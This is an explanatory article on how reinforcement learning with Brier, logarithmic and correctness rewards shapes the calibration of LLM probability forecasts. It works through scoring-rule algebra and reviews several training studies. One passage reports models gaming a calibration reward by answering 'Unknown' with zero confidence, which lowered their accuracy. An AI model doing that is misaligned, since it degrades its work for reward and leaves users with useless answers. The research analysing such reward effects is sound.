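# Why reinforcement learning on yes-or-no outcomes can push probability forecasts to 0% or 100%

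## Forecasting questions, the Brier score and reinforcement learning

Event forecasting means estimating the probability that a given event will happen by a given date, for example that a central bank will cut rates before June. People have long done this, and researchers now train large language models to do it too, often by reinforcement learning. The model states a probability, and a formula later computes a reward from that probability and the outcome. The usual formula is the Brier score, which gives the highest average reward when the model states the true probability. Some models trained this way have nonetheless drifted towards answers near 0% or 100% on questions where the evidence doesn't justify such confidence. Other models' percentages have come to match the frequency of events better than before.

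### From the question date to the resolution date

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains the field's vocabulary with a question about the rocket company SpaceX. On 12 December 2023, the *question date*, someone asks whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. A forecaster may use only information known before the question date. The answer becomes known on 14 March 2024, the *resolution date*, and it is yes. A question with only two possible answers is binary, and its outcome is written as y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not.

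The wording of a question can change its answer. Elsewhere in the same paper, the event is an orbital flight that circles the Earth, which a spacecraft could complete without returning intact. Careful question sets therefore include rules for deciding the answer. For example, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a question dated 3 December 2025 on whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The question's rules exclude informal understandings and one-sided pauses in the fighting, and require confirmation from official state sources or major international news outlets.

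Once a question resolves, the outcome y and the forecast q, the probability that the forecaster stated, are both public. Nobody ever observes the *hidden probability* p, which is the chance of the event given what one could have known when making the forecast. For example, an event that happens in March may have had a p below 100% when it was forecast in December.

Lee and colleagues sketch where p could come from in the SpaceX case. Suppose that a preliminary test takes place in February. Give it a 60% chance of going well, and let the final flight succeed with probability 90% after a good test and 30% after a bad one (the numbers are invented). In December, then,

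p = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

After the test, p is either 0.9 or 0.3, although the question and its eventual outcome have not changed. So 66% in December and 90% in late February can both be the right forecast. The training method in *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this by having the model forecast the same event on several dates before it resolves, which turns 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. The paper also distinguishes the probability supported by all the published evidence from the probability supported by the articles the model found. A model that searched badly can miss p even if it weighs its own articles perfectly.

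Statisticians call uncertainty that more knowledge would remove *epistemic*, and irreducible uncertainty *aleatoric*. Levy (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, illustrates the difference with a die. A forecaster can find out how many sides the die has. But a forecaster who cannot model the physics of the throw cannot know which face a fair six-sided die will show, so the best available forecast for a six stays at 1/6.

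An election involves both kinds of uncertainty. Reading the polls and the economic data removes some ignorance, but early in a close presidential race no expert can know who will win. Lee and colleagues add that the expert can't know the exact probability either. Forecasters have to estimate p, whereas for the die it follows from counting the sides, and they can't rerun the campaign a hundred times to check their estimate.

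### The Brier score

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where the grading of forecasts had been a sore subject for decades. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described forecasters who were "playing the system": they issued whatever would score well, which was not always what they believed. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so. For a binary question, its modern form is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

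Brier score = (q − y)²

Lower is better. Three small cases show how it behaves:

- A forecast of 70%, and the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- A forecast of 70%, and the event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.
- A forecast of 50%: 0.25, whatever happens.

Someone who always answers 50% therefore scores exactly 0.25 on any set of questions, so 0.25 is the customary mark of a forecaster with no skill. Squaring the error penalizes overstatement heavily. Moving from 70% to 100% reduces the penalty by 0.09 if the event happens and increases it by 0.51 if it does not.

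Over many events with the same hidden probability p, a forecaster gets the best average Brier score by stating q = p, as the next section proves. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. The Brier score is also strictly proper, meaning that every other forecast gets a worse average score.

Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. His original formula counted the error once for "rain" and again for "no rain", so his scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. On the modern scale, the forecaster scored about 0.095. The best constant forecast, 30% every time, would have scored 0.21, and always forecasting the long-run climate average of 20% would have scored 0.22. Knowing how often it rains therefore improves the score somewhat, but knowing when it will rain improves it much more.

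### Calibration and expected calibration error

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. No single forecast can be calibrated or miscalibrated. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a forecast of 0.7 as calibrated "only in aggregate".

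Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error, or ECE. Forecasts are grouped into bins by probability, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean forecast and the share of its events that happened, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. For example, if a forecaster gives five events an 80% chance and three happen (60%), and gives five others a 20% chance and one happens (20%), the gaps are 0.2 and 0. Each bin holds half the forecasts, so the ECE is 0.10.

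Two other forecasters could have answered the same ten questions quite differently:

| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on five questions, 20% on the other five | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 40% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 100% on the first five, 0% on the other five | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The forecaster who said 40% throughout is perfectly calibrated, since four of the ten events happened, but has a worse Brier score than the first forecaster because giving every event the same probability doesn't separate likely events from unlikely ones. The forecaster in the last row backed the same side as the first on every question. Both were right seven times out of ten, so counting correct calls would rate them equal, even though the last forecaster's probabilities were worse.

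Ten questions are far too few to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. Even if events given an 80% chance do happen 80% of the time, exactly three of five such forecasts will come true about 20% of the time. Published ECE figures are based on hundreds or thousands of forecasts, but they still depend somewhat on how the researchers chose the bins, so small differences between papers deserve little weight.

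### How training uses the score

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and picks each one partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt vary. Reinforcement learning relies on this variation.

The training questions have already resolved, but the developers show the model only news from before the question date. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. It answers each question eight times in the experiments of Turtel and colleagues, and sixteen or thirty-two times in Levy's. A program extracts the final probability from each answer and computes the reward, which is the *negative* Brier score because training increases the reward and a lower Brier score is better.

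Suppose that four answers to one question end in 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%, and that the event happened. Their rewards are about −0.20, −0.12, −0.06 and −0.02, with an average of about −0.10. Subtracting the average gives each answer its *advantage*, the amount by which it beat or fell short of the group:

| Forecast | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | −0.2025 | −0.10 |
| 65% | −0.1225 | −0.02 |
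| 75% | −0.0625 | +0.04 |
| 85% | −0.0225 | +0.08 |

The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the answers ending in 75% and 85% become a little more likely and the other two a little less. The adjustment covers the whole answer, including the reasoning, although only the final forecast was graded. If the event had not happened, the ranking of the answers would have reversed, and the 55% answer would have been reinforced most. Each update changes little, but hundreds of them, from one question to the next, can considerably change how a model answers.

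Researchers call this family of methods reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because an automatic check supplies the reward instead of a human judge. It became well known for its use in mathematics and coding. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, compares answers within a group much as described above. Its standard form also includes a step, explained in a later section, that matters a great deal for forecasting.

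### Market prices as a reference

Researchers can't observe p, so they need another benchmark to judge whether a forecast was sensible. Most use a prediction market, a site such as Polymarket or Kalshi where people trade on whether events will happen. A "yes" share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the share trades at 66 cents, the market's implied probability is 66%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 80% expects to profit by buying at that price, which pushes the price up.

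The market price has a practical advantage over the outcome because it is available on the question date. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took the Polymarket price of each test question at the moment they cut off the model's news, so that both forecasts were based on the same state of the world. Over 1,265 questions, the market's Brier score was 0.151, which was much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50% and better than the score of every model they tested.

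*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) showed that, under a broad class of models, prices are usually close to the average belief of traders. This supports reading a price of 66 cents as a probability of roughly 66%, but the traders' average belief can be wrong. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), an analysis of 353 million trades, found that prices were persistently too close to 50% in political markets and too far from 50% in weather markets near their deadline.

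Two days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, for example, Kalshi traders gave the Democrats a 69% chance of taking the Senate and Polymarket traders gave them 72%, according to *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026). The political scientists Croucher interviewed thought the markets largely reflected the polls. *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that the markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the race, and did better only near Election Day, as the polls went out of date. A market price is only an estimate of p, though probably the best one that researchers can get in bulk.

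### Extreme forecasts from a proper score

Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the score by giving only probabilities of zero or one, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself" and would learn this after a little experience with the score.

A model can still make overconfident forecasts after extensive reinforcement learning on the Brier score. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO, using the negative Brier score as its reward. Of its forecasts, 39.3% were below 10% or above 90%, and many of these were exactly 0% or 100%. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times during a press appearance with French president Emmanuel Macron. The model described the probability as "almost zero" in its reasoning but gave 0.000 as its answer.

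A proper score gives the highest expected reward for honest probabilities, and training a language model with one pushes its forecasts to 0% or 100% only in some cases. Turtel and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model with five different proper scores, and all five lowered both its Brier score and its ECE. With the Brier reward, the ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.057. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used another proper score as the reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the actual outcome. On the same data, some training algorithms produced well-calibrated models, while standard GRPO produced an extremely overconfident one.

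## What a single yes-or-no outcome rewards

Lee and colleagues argue that forecasts become extreme because models can get a higher reward by moving their answers towards 0% or 100%, "regardless of whether their reasoning or information search supports such confidence". A little algebra shows that this holds for most single outcomes but not for the average over many. If it held for both, it would be hard to explain why outcome rewards have improved calibration in some training runs.

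### One outcome and the average over many

Take an event with hidden probability p and a forecast q. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (q − 1)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p,

and adding and subtracting p² gives

expected Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so no forecast can reduce it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and zero only when the outcome is certain. The forecaster controls only (q − p)², which is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Ye and colleagues extend this to questions with more than two possible answers, where a wrong forecast raises the expected score by the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the true ones. The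 result holds for every forecast, including exactly 0% and 100%.

The score for a single outcome depends only on the forecast q and whether the event happened, not on p. If the event happened, the score is (1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 1. If it did not happen, the score is q², which is lowest at q = 0. In hindsight, the best forecast is always 0% or 100%, whatever probability the evidence supported beforehand.

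Suppose that p is 0.7:

| Forecast | Score if it happens (7 in 10) | Score if it does not (3 in 10) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A forecast of 100% scores 0.09 better than a forecast of 70% in the seven cases out of ten where the event happens, and 0.51 worse in the other three. Over ten events, the 100% forecast gains 0.63 and loses 1.53 on average, a net loss of 0.09 per event, which equals (1 − 0.7)².

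So a model that pushes its forecast too far toward the likelier answer will usually get a higher reward on the next outcome but a lower reward on average. Lee and colleagues partly concede this in the same passage, where they write that a model that overfits to 0% and 100% misses the probabilities that would minimize the Brier score. Their claim is best read as describing what a model can gain on questions whose outcomes it has already been graded on.

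How many outcomes does it take before honesty pays? The algebra above also works for a finite set of events, with the share that happened, f, in place of p. Giving every event in the set the same forecast q produces an average score of (q − f)² + f(1 − f). Saying 100% throughout therefore beats saying 70% throughout whenever more than 85% of the events happened, since 85% is halfway between the two forecasts. If each event really has a 70% chance and the events are independent, this occurs with the following frequency:

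| Number of events | Chance that "100%" beats "70%" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 100 | under 0.1% |

A forecasting question resolves only once, so the average has to be taken over different questions. Ye and colleagues state that their expectation is over a population of questions and does not assume that rerunning a resolved question would produce a new outcome. Averaging helps a model only to the extent that the model treats different questions alike, for example by applying what it learned from one close election to another.

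However, one outcome can determine the scores of forecasts from several dates. In the SpaceX example, p changed between December and February, but the same y is used to score both months' forecasts. Each forecast still gets its best expected score at the p for its date, because we take each date's expectation separately. But four forecasts of one launch provide only one outcome, so if the launch succeeds, 100% is the best answer in hindsight on all four dates.

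Forecasts that are right on average can still score badly if they vary from one answer to the next. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and a model gives 100% in 70% of its answers and 0% in the rest. Its average forecast is correct, but its expected Brier score is 0.42, twice that of a model that always forecasts 70%, because the variance of the forecasts adds to the expected score. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which concerns models that grade other models' answers, proves that the best policy under a Brier reward is always to state the true probability.

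### Rewards that do favour extremes on average

The argument so far depends on squaring the error. A natural alternative is the absolute error |q − y|, which is just the number of percentage points by which the forecast missed. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

The expected error is a straight line in q, so unless it is flat, its lowest point is at one end. The best forecast is therefore 100% whenever p is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. With p = 0.7, the expected error is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is 0.42 for the honest forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Moving from 70% to 100% lowers the error by 0.3 if the event happens and raises it by 0.3 if it does not, and the event is more likely to happen than not. The Brier score prevents this because the same move raises the penalty for a miss much more than it lowers the penalty for a hit.

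*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites one such proposed reward, which penalizes the absolute difference between a model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy, and notes that it is not proper. The smoothing probably reduces the harm. Absolute error is smallest at the median of the target, which is 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no outcome but can be anywhere in between for a smoothed accuracy.

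The standard reward in mathematics and coding, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, has the same defect. Let the model answer "yes" with probability q and "no" otherwise. Its expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q,

which is exactly one minus the expected absolute error, and so another straight line. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time to questions with p = 0.7 is right in 58% of cases, and one that always answers "yes" is right in 70%. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, put it this way: such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, likewise expect it to produce an overconfident model.

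The result is different if the model writes down a percentage and the grader checks only which side of 50% it falls on. Then 51% and 100% get the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the percentage toward either one.

### Correctness minus the stated probability

A small change fixes the 1-or-0 reward. Gan and colleagues and Antunes and colleagues both work on models that return a probability for each option in a fixed list without writing any text. Training can sample one option from those probabilities and reward it with its correctness (1 or 0) minus the probability the model gave it. The higher that probability, the smaller the reward for a right answer and the larger the penalty for a wrong one.

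The effect is easiest to see with two options. Suppose that the event happens. The model answers "yes" with probability q, for a reward of 1 − q, and "no" with probability 1 − q, for a reward of −(1 − q). Reinforcement learning multiplies each reward by the change in the logarithm of that answer's probability. On average over the sampled answers the logarithm cancels, which leaves each reward multiplied by the change in the probability itself. Raising q by a small amount raises the chance of "yes" by that amount and lowers the chance of "no" equally, so the average push on q is

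(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 2(1 − q).

If the event does not happen, "yes" gets −q and "no" gets +q, and the average push is −2q. Both cases fit the formula 2(y − q), which is the slope of −(q − y)², so the average update is the same as if the model had been trained directly on the Brier score. Antunes and colleagues, who credit the observation to the developer of an open model called eve-rlcd, describe this update as half the Brier gradient because they use Brier's original formula, which gives scores twice as large. Averaged over outcomes, the push is 2(p − q), which is zero only when the forecast equals the hidden probability.

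The average reward, however, is not highest at q = p. When p = 0.7, it is zero for a forecast of 70% and 0.02 for a forecast of 60%. The method works because training treats each reward as a fixed number, even though changing q would also change the reward. An optimizer that accounted for this would settle on 60%. What a model learns therefore depends on both the reward's formula and how the algorithm uses the reward.

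Gan and colleagues tried this on 10,027 test decisions, mostly classification, reasoning and reading questions. Accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary supervised training, which uses the correct answers directly (71.7% against 72.0%). On questions that had answers, the ECE was 0.076 against 0.093, and it was lower in each of three repeated runs. But the model was slightly worse at noticing when a question lacked the necessary evidence, and it confidently answered 21.6% of such questions, against 17.5% with supervised training.

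Antunes and colleagues see little reason to sample answers when the correct one is known, since training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum without the sampling noise. This argument is convincing for their models, but it does not apply to a forecaster that writes out its reasoning before giving a number. The developers want to change that reasoning too, and the outcome does not show which reasoning would have been better.

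### The Brier and logarithmic scores near 0% and 100%

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which Bereket and Leskovec used as their reward. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, so this score is strictly proper too. The two scores penalize wrong forecasts by different amounts, and the difference is largest for forecasts near 0% or 100%.

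For an event with a 90% chance, the expected cost of overstating it, compared with saying 90%, is:

| Forecast | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.0098 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.0100 | infinite |

The columns are in different units, so only the change down each column matters. Moving a forecast from 99% to 100% raises the model's expected Brier loss by less than a quarter, whereas under the logarithmic score a single miss at 100% gives an infinite loss. The Brier score is proper at the extremes but nearly flat there, so the luck of a few outcomes easily outweighs its small average penalty.

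This difference also affects what "overconfident" means. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) discusses a definition under which forecasters are overconfident if moving all their forecasts part of the way towards 50% would improve their score. Where a partly moved forecast lands depends on the scoring rule. Averaging the percentages suits the Brier score and puts the halfway point between 2% and 50% at 26%. The logarithmic score calls for averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives 12.5%. On that scale, the gap between 2% and 0.2% is large, although it is only 1.8 percentage points.

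Because logarithmic loss penalizes confident errors heavily, a wrongly recorded outcome can dominate training. Antunes and colleagues add a Brier term to their loss for this reason. Gan and colleagues use the same combination, and when they removed the Brier term, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.093 to 0.104. In their test, logarithmic loss alone therefore gave a less well calibrated model than the combination.

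Developers also cap the penalty, because they cannot compute with an infinite one, and how they cap it affects whether the honest forecast remains optimal. *Judging with Confidence* treats every forecast below some small limit as equal to that limit, and every forecast above an upper limit as equal to that upper limit. The honest forecast remains optimal, but the reward no longer distinguishes between forecasts beyond the limits. Ye and colleagues examine a version that only puts a floor of 0.001 under the probability of the actual outcome. A forecast of 100% then keeps its full reward when it is right and receives only a limited penalty when it is wrong, so the capped score is no longer proper. They show that for an event with, say, a 99.95% chance, claiming certainty has a higher expected reward than forecasting honestly.

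By the same arithmetic, the advantage disappears for events with a probability below about 99.7%. A floor this low can push a nearly certain forecast to 100%, but it cannot explain why a model would forecast 100% when the evidence supports 70%. Ye and colleagues' main runs used the Brier reward, which needs no floor.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

In much of the research on calibration, the model answers a question and then states how likely its answer is to be right. The model can therefore influence p, the chance that the answer is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that adding a fixed bonus for correctness to a proper score leaves the honest q optimal. With the Brier score, an honest model's expected reward is then p², so better answers always raise it. With the logarithmic score, better answers do not always raise it. An honest model with a 50% chance of being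 right expects a reward of −0.19, but it could get 0 by giving a hopeless answer and assigning it 0%.

Tan and colleagues found this behavior when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions with some of the source passages removed. On the hardest questions, rewarding correctness alone led to 21% accuracy, and adding a Brier penalty to the correctness bonus led to 20%. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty cut accuracy to 10%, and the logarithmic version cut it to 2%. Some trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Such forecasts are extreme but perfectly calibrated, because the answers are wrong. A model could do the same on an open-ended forecasting question, where it names its own answer, but not when asked whether two countries will sign a ceasefire, because answering badly doesn't make the event less likely.

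The same study analyses rewards that are all compatible with honesty but differ in how they treat small errors. Tan and colleagues say that a reward has an *overconfidence bias* if overstating p by some amount always costs less, on average, than understating it by the same amount, and an *underconfidence bias* in the opposite case. Applying four of their formulas to an answer with a 70% chance of being right gives these expected costs:

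| Reward | Cost of saying 90% | Cost of saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Overconfidence-4 is one of a family of rewards that Tan and colleagues designed to punish errors less as the stated confidence rises. The hybrid resembles the Brier score at low confidence and the logarithmic score near 100%. The Brier reward has neither bias, because its penalty is the squared distance whether the forecast is too high or too low. Every reward in the table except the correctness-only one, which ignores the stated confidence, is still highest on average for the honest 70%. A bias therefore matters only if training leaves the model's forecast somewhat away from 70%, as it usually does in practice.

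The experimental results mostly matched the predicted order. On a mathematics dataset, the correctness-only reward left the model most overconfident, the most lenient reward in the Overconfidence family left it slightly less overconfident, and the Brier and hybrid rewards produced well-calibrated models. Three models on up to four datasets showed a similar trend, with one exception that Tan and colleagues attribute to badly formatted answers. All the questions had definite answers, so the results may not fully carry over to forecasting, where the outcome is uncertain even for a perfect reasoner.

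The correctness-only reward gives no extra credit for higher stated confidence, yet the model trained on it was the most overconfident. Some extreme forecasts may therefore be left over from a model's earlier training, without any reward having encouraged them.

For a model to *become* more extreme than its evidence supports under a properly computed Brier reward, something has to break the link between the expected score and what the model learns. There are two main candidates:

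- Training uses too few outcomes and shows them too often, so the model learns what happened in each case, and for a known outcome the best forecast is 0% or 100%.
- The algorithm distorts the rewards before it updates the model. Ye and colleagues prove that rescaling rewards by an amount that depends on the outcome can make even a strictly proper score favour the wrong probability.

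## How the reward differs from those in mathematics and coding

Models that learn mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning are also trained on the same problems several times, often with the same GRPO algorithm. Lee and colleagues give two reasons why overfitting should do more harm in forecasting. First, a memorized answer to a mathematics problem is still right when the problem comes up again, but a memorized outcome is the wrong forecast even for an identical situation. Second, a model rarely reaches a correct answer or a working program by luck, while a forecast of 100% gets the full reward whenever the event happens. The first reason is sound, but the second is only partly true, because mathematics training that checks only the final answer also rewards a good deal of bad reasoning.

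### Memorized answers

If a model memorizes 42 as the correct answer to a training problem, 42 is still correct when the same problem appears in a test. But suppose the model trains on a question about whether a fair coin will land heads, the coin lands heads, and the model memorizes "100%". The next toss is the same in every way a forecaster could know about, and the right forecast for it is 50%.

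Forecasting p for an event with probability p gives an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). Using the outcome of an independent event with the same p as the forecast doubles that to 2p(1 − p), as does answering 100% with probability p and 0% otherwise. The score rises from 0.25 to 0.50 for a fair coin, and from 0.09 to 0.18 for an event with a 90% chance, so memorizing outcomes worsens the score most, in absolute terms, when p is near 50%. In mathematics, a given answer is either right or wrong every time, so p is 0 or 1 and memorizing the outcome does not worsen the score.

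Identical situations rarely recur outside games of chance. In practice, the danger is that a model memorizes a forecast of 100% for one event and then gives the same forecast for events that only look similar.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

Lee and colleagues write that in mathematics and coding it is "nearly impossible" to get correct answers without sound intermediate steps. Studies that checked the steps have produced conflicting evidence on this.

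In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), people read the solutions that language models had written to 146 olympiad-type problems. The models reached the correct final answer 117 times, but the reasoning was sound in only 49.6% of those cases. In one group of problems, none of the 13 correct answers had sound reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a lower rate of flawed reasoning for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Over 2,000 samples, 26% of the correct responses contained flawed reasoning, as judged by the language model Claude. By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested several models on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, and found that right answers from invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

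These studies used different problems, models and judges, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The olympiad graders also counted incomplete arguments as failures, though a solver who spots a pattern without proving it has omitted a step rather than guessed. A blind guess has almost no chance of being right on most such problems. Answers in the American competition AIME, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right once in a thousand tries. But the checkers often reward partly justified answers. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) treats these as false positives and tries to remove them by grading the steps as well.

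The number of possible answers probably matters more than the subject. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also includes a task in which a model decides which of two responses is better and writes a critique explaining its choice. Models often picked the right response but gave a flawed critique. A random guess is right half the time in that task, and a yes-or-no forecasting question also has only two possible answers.

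Scoring forecasts by outcomes penalizes some good forecasts as well as rewarding some bad ones. In the two-way choice, a model that picked the wrong response had almost always written a wrong critique too, so a wrong choice was good evidence of bad reasoning. But when a forecaster correctly gives events a 70% chance, about three in ten won't happen, and each of those brings a Brier penalty of 0.49 even though the reasoning was sound.

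### Levy's coin-flip experiment

How much does this randomness slow learning down? With real events it is hard to tell, because nobody knows the hidden probability. Levy got round the problem by turning school mathematics into a kind of forecasting. The experiment used GSM8K, a collection of simple word problems, and kept only those with answers between 25 and 75. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then trained with GRPO under three conditions:

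- **Regular.** The reward depended on the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one.
- **Randomized.** The correct answer served as a probability, and a random draw replaced it with 100 or 0. If the correct answer was 60, the target was 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise.
- **Format only.** The model got a reward for laying out its response properly, whatever number it gave.

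The model saw an ordinary word problem each time. Because squared error is a proper score, the correct answer also had the best expected reward in the randomized condition. A single draw could still favour a wrong answer. Take a problem whose answer is 60, and compare a response of 60 with a mistaken response of 70, writing both as probabilities:

| Response | Penalty if the target is 100 | Penalty if the target is 0 | Average penalty |
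|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

In the randomized condition, the mistake scores 0.07 higher than the right response in six draws out of ten and 0.13 lower in the other four. The right response therefore scores 0.01 higher on average, the same margin it has on every draw in the regular condition. In the randomized condition, it takes nearly a hundred draws for the average margin to be as large as its standard error.

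Levy measured how often the model gave the original correct answer. Two initial runs of the randomized condition differed only in their random draws, but one scored close to the regular condition and the other close to the format-only condition, so Levy repeated the randomized condition with several random seeds. After 512 examples, its accuracy averaged about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.025 between runs. The regular condition had reached 0.75 and the format-only condition about 0.675.

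Levy concludes that the random outcomes were harmful in most runs, because the model did worse with them than with no information about the answers. The gap between the random and regular conditions is four standard deviations, which is convincing. The gap between the random and format-only conditions is only one standard deviation, and the figure of 0.675 comes from one run, so "no clear benefit" would be a safer reading than "harm". The measure also counts only exact answers, so it doesn't show whether the wrong ones had moved towards 0 and 100 or were ordinary arithmetic errors.

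The test was probably harsher than real forecasting in that its outcomes were noisier, since many real questions have fairly predictable answers. Every answer in the test was between 25 and 75, so the unavoidable part of the Brier score, p(1 − p), was at least 0.1875 for each problem. On the Polymarket questions that Turtel and colleagues used in 2025, the market's whole Brier score was 0.151, and the unavoidable part can't have been much larger than that. Levy thinks a model can learn from either kind of target, but that exact probabilities make training faster by orders of magnitude. Levy later trained on market prices for real events.

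In a note added to the thesis on 25 October 2026, Levy says that the GSM8K runs predated research showing that GRPO gives better-calibrated models without its standard-deviation normalization, which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Levy regrets not removing this step and believes that keeping it "weakens the outcome-based results". The accuracy of 0.65 therefore reflects both random outcomes and an algorithm poorly suited to them, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

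### Confidence under a correctness reward

Training on mathematics can also make a model overconfident, even though the answers are not random. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, though it still got more than half of them wrong. The variance of its confidence across answers fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

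Part of the explanation is that a correctness reward does not encourage a model to spread its probability over several correct solutions. A model that does so is right just as often as one that puts all its probability on a single correct solution, so both earn the same reward. Ma and colleagues argue that the single-solution policy is the best one, but their proof shows only that it is one of the best. A model that habitually puts all its probability on one solution may also do so on new problems that it gets wrong.

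The model became more overconfident by one measure of confidence and less overconfident by another. Ma and colleagues used both the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens and the percentage that it stated in words. They also report a variant of the ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for the token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for the stated percentages. Accuracy rose by about 11 points, and stated confidence probably rose too, but by less than accuracy did. The forecasts discussed here are stated percentages, so the evidence that mathematics training makes them worse is weaker than the jump from 0.88 to 0.98 suggests.

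### Adding a Brier term

*Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a simple way to make a mathematics model care about its stated confidence. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses how uncertain it is, and then states a confidence q. The reward combines the correctness bonus and the Brier penalty described earlier. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, it is

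c − (q − c)².

A wrong answer gets −0.25 at 50% confidence and −0.81 at 90%, while a right answer gets 0.75 and 0.99.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and, separately, on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several passages. They had removed some of the necessary passages, so the model had good reason to be uncertain about some answers.

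| Test | Before training | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics, ECE | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics-trained model on other subjects, ECE | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The correctness reward lowered the ECE on the subject the model was trained on, presumably because accuracy caught up with the model's high confidence. On other subjects, where accuracy improved less, calibration got slightly worse. RLCR improved calibration on both the training subject and the others, although an ECE of 0.25 is still poor. Most of RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA came from its reward. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

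Ma and colleagues found that RLCR can reduce accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, it cut the ECE from 0.515 to 0.224, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%. That competition has only thirty problems, so the loss is about two problems. Across all five sets of problems, average accuracy fell by about one point, from 57.4% to 56.5%. On one programming benchmark, it fell from 32.0% to 26.7%. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, because training that makes correct answers more likely also tends to raise confidence, which the calibration term is meant to lower.

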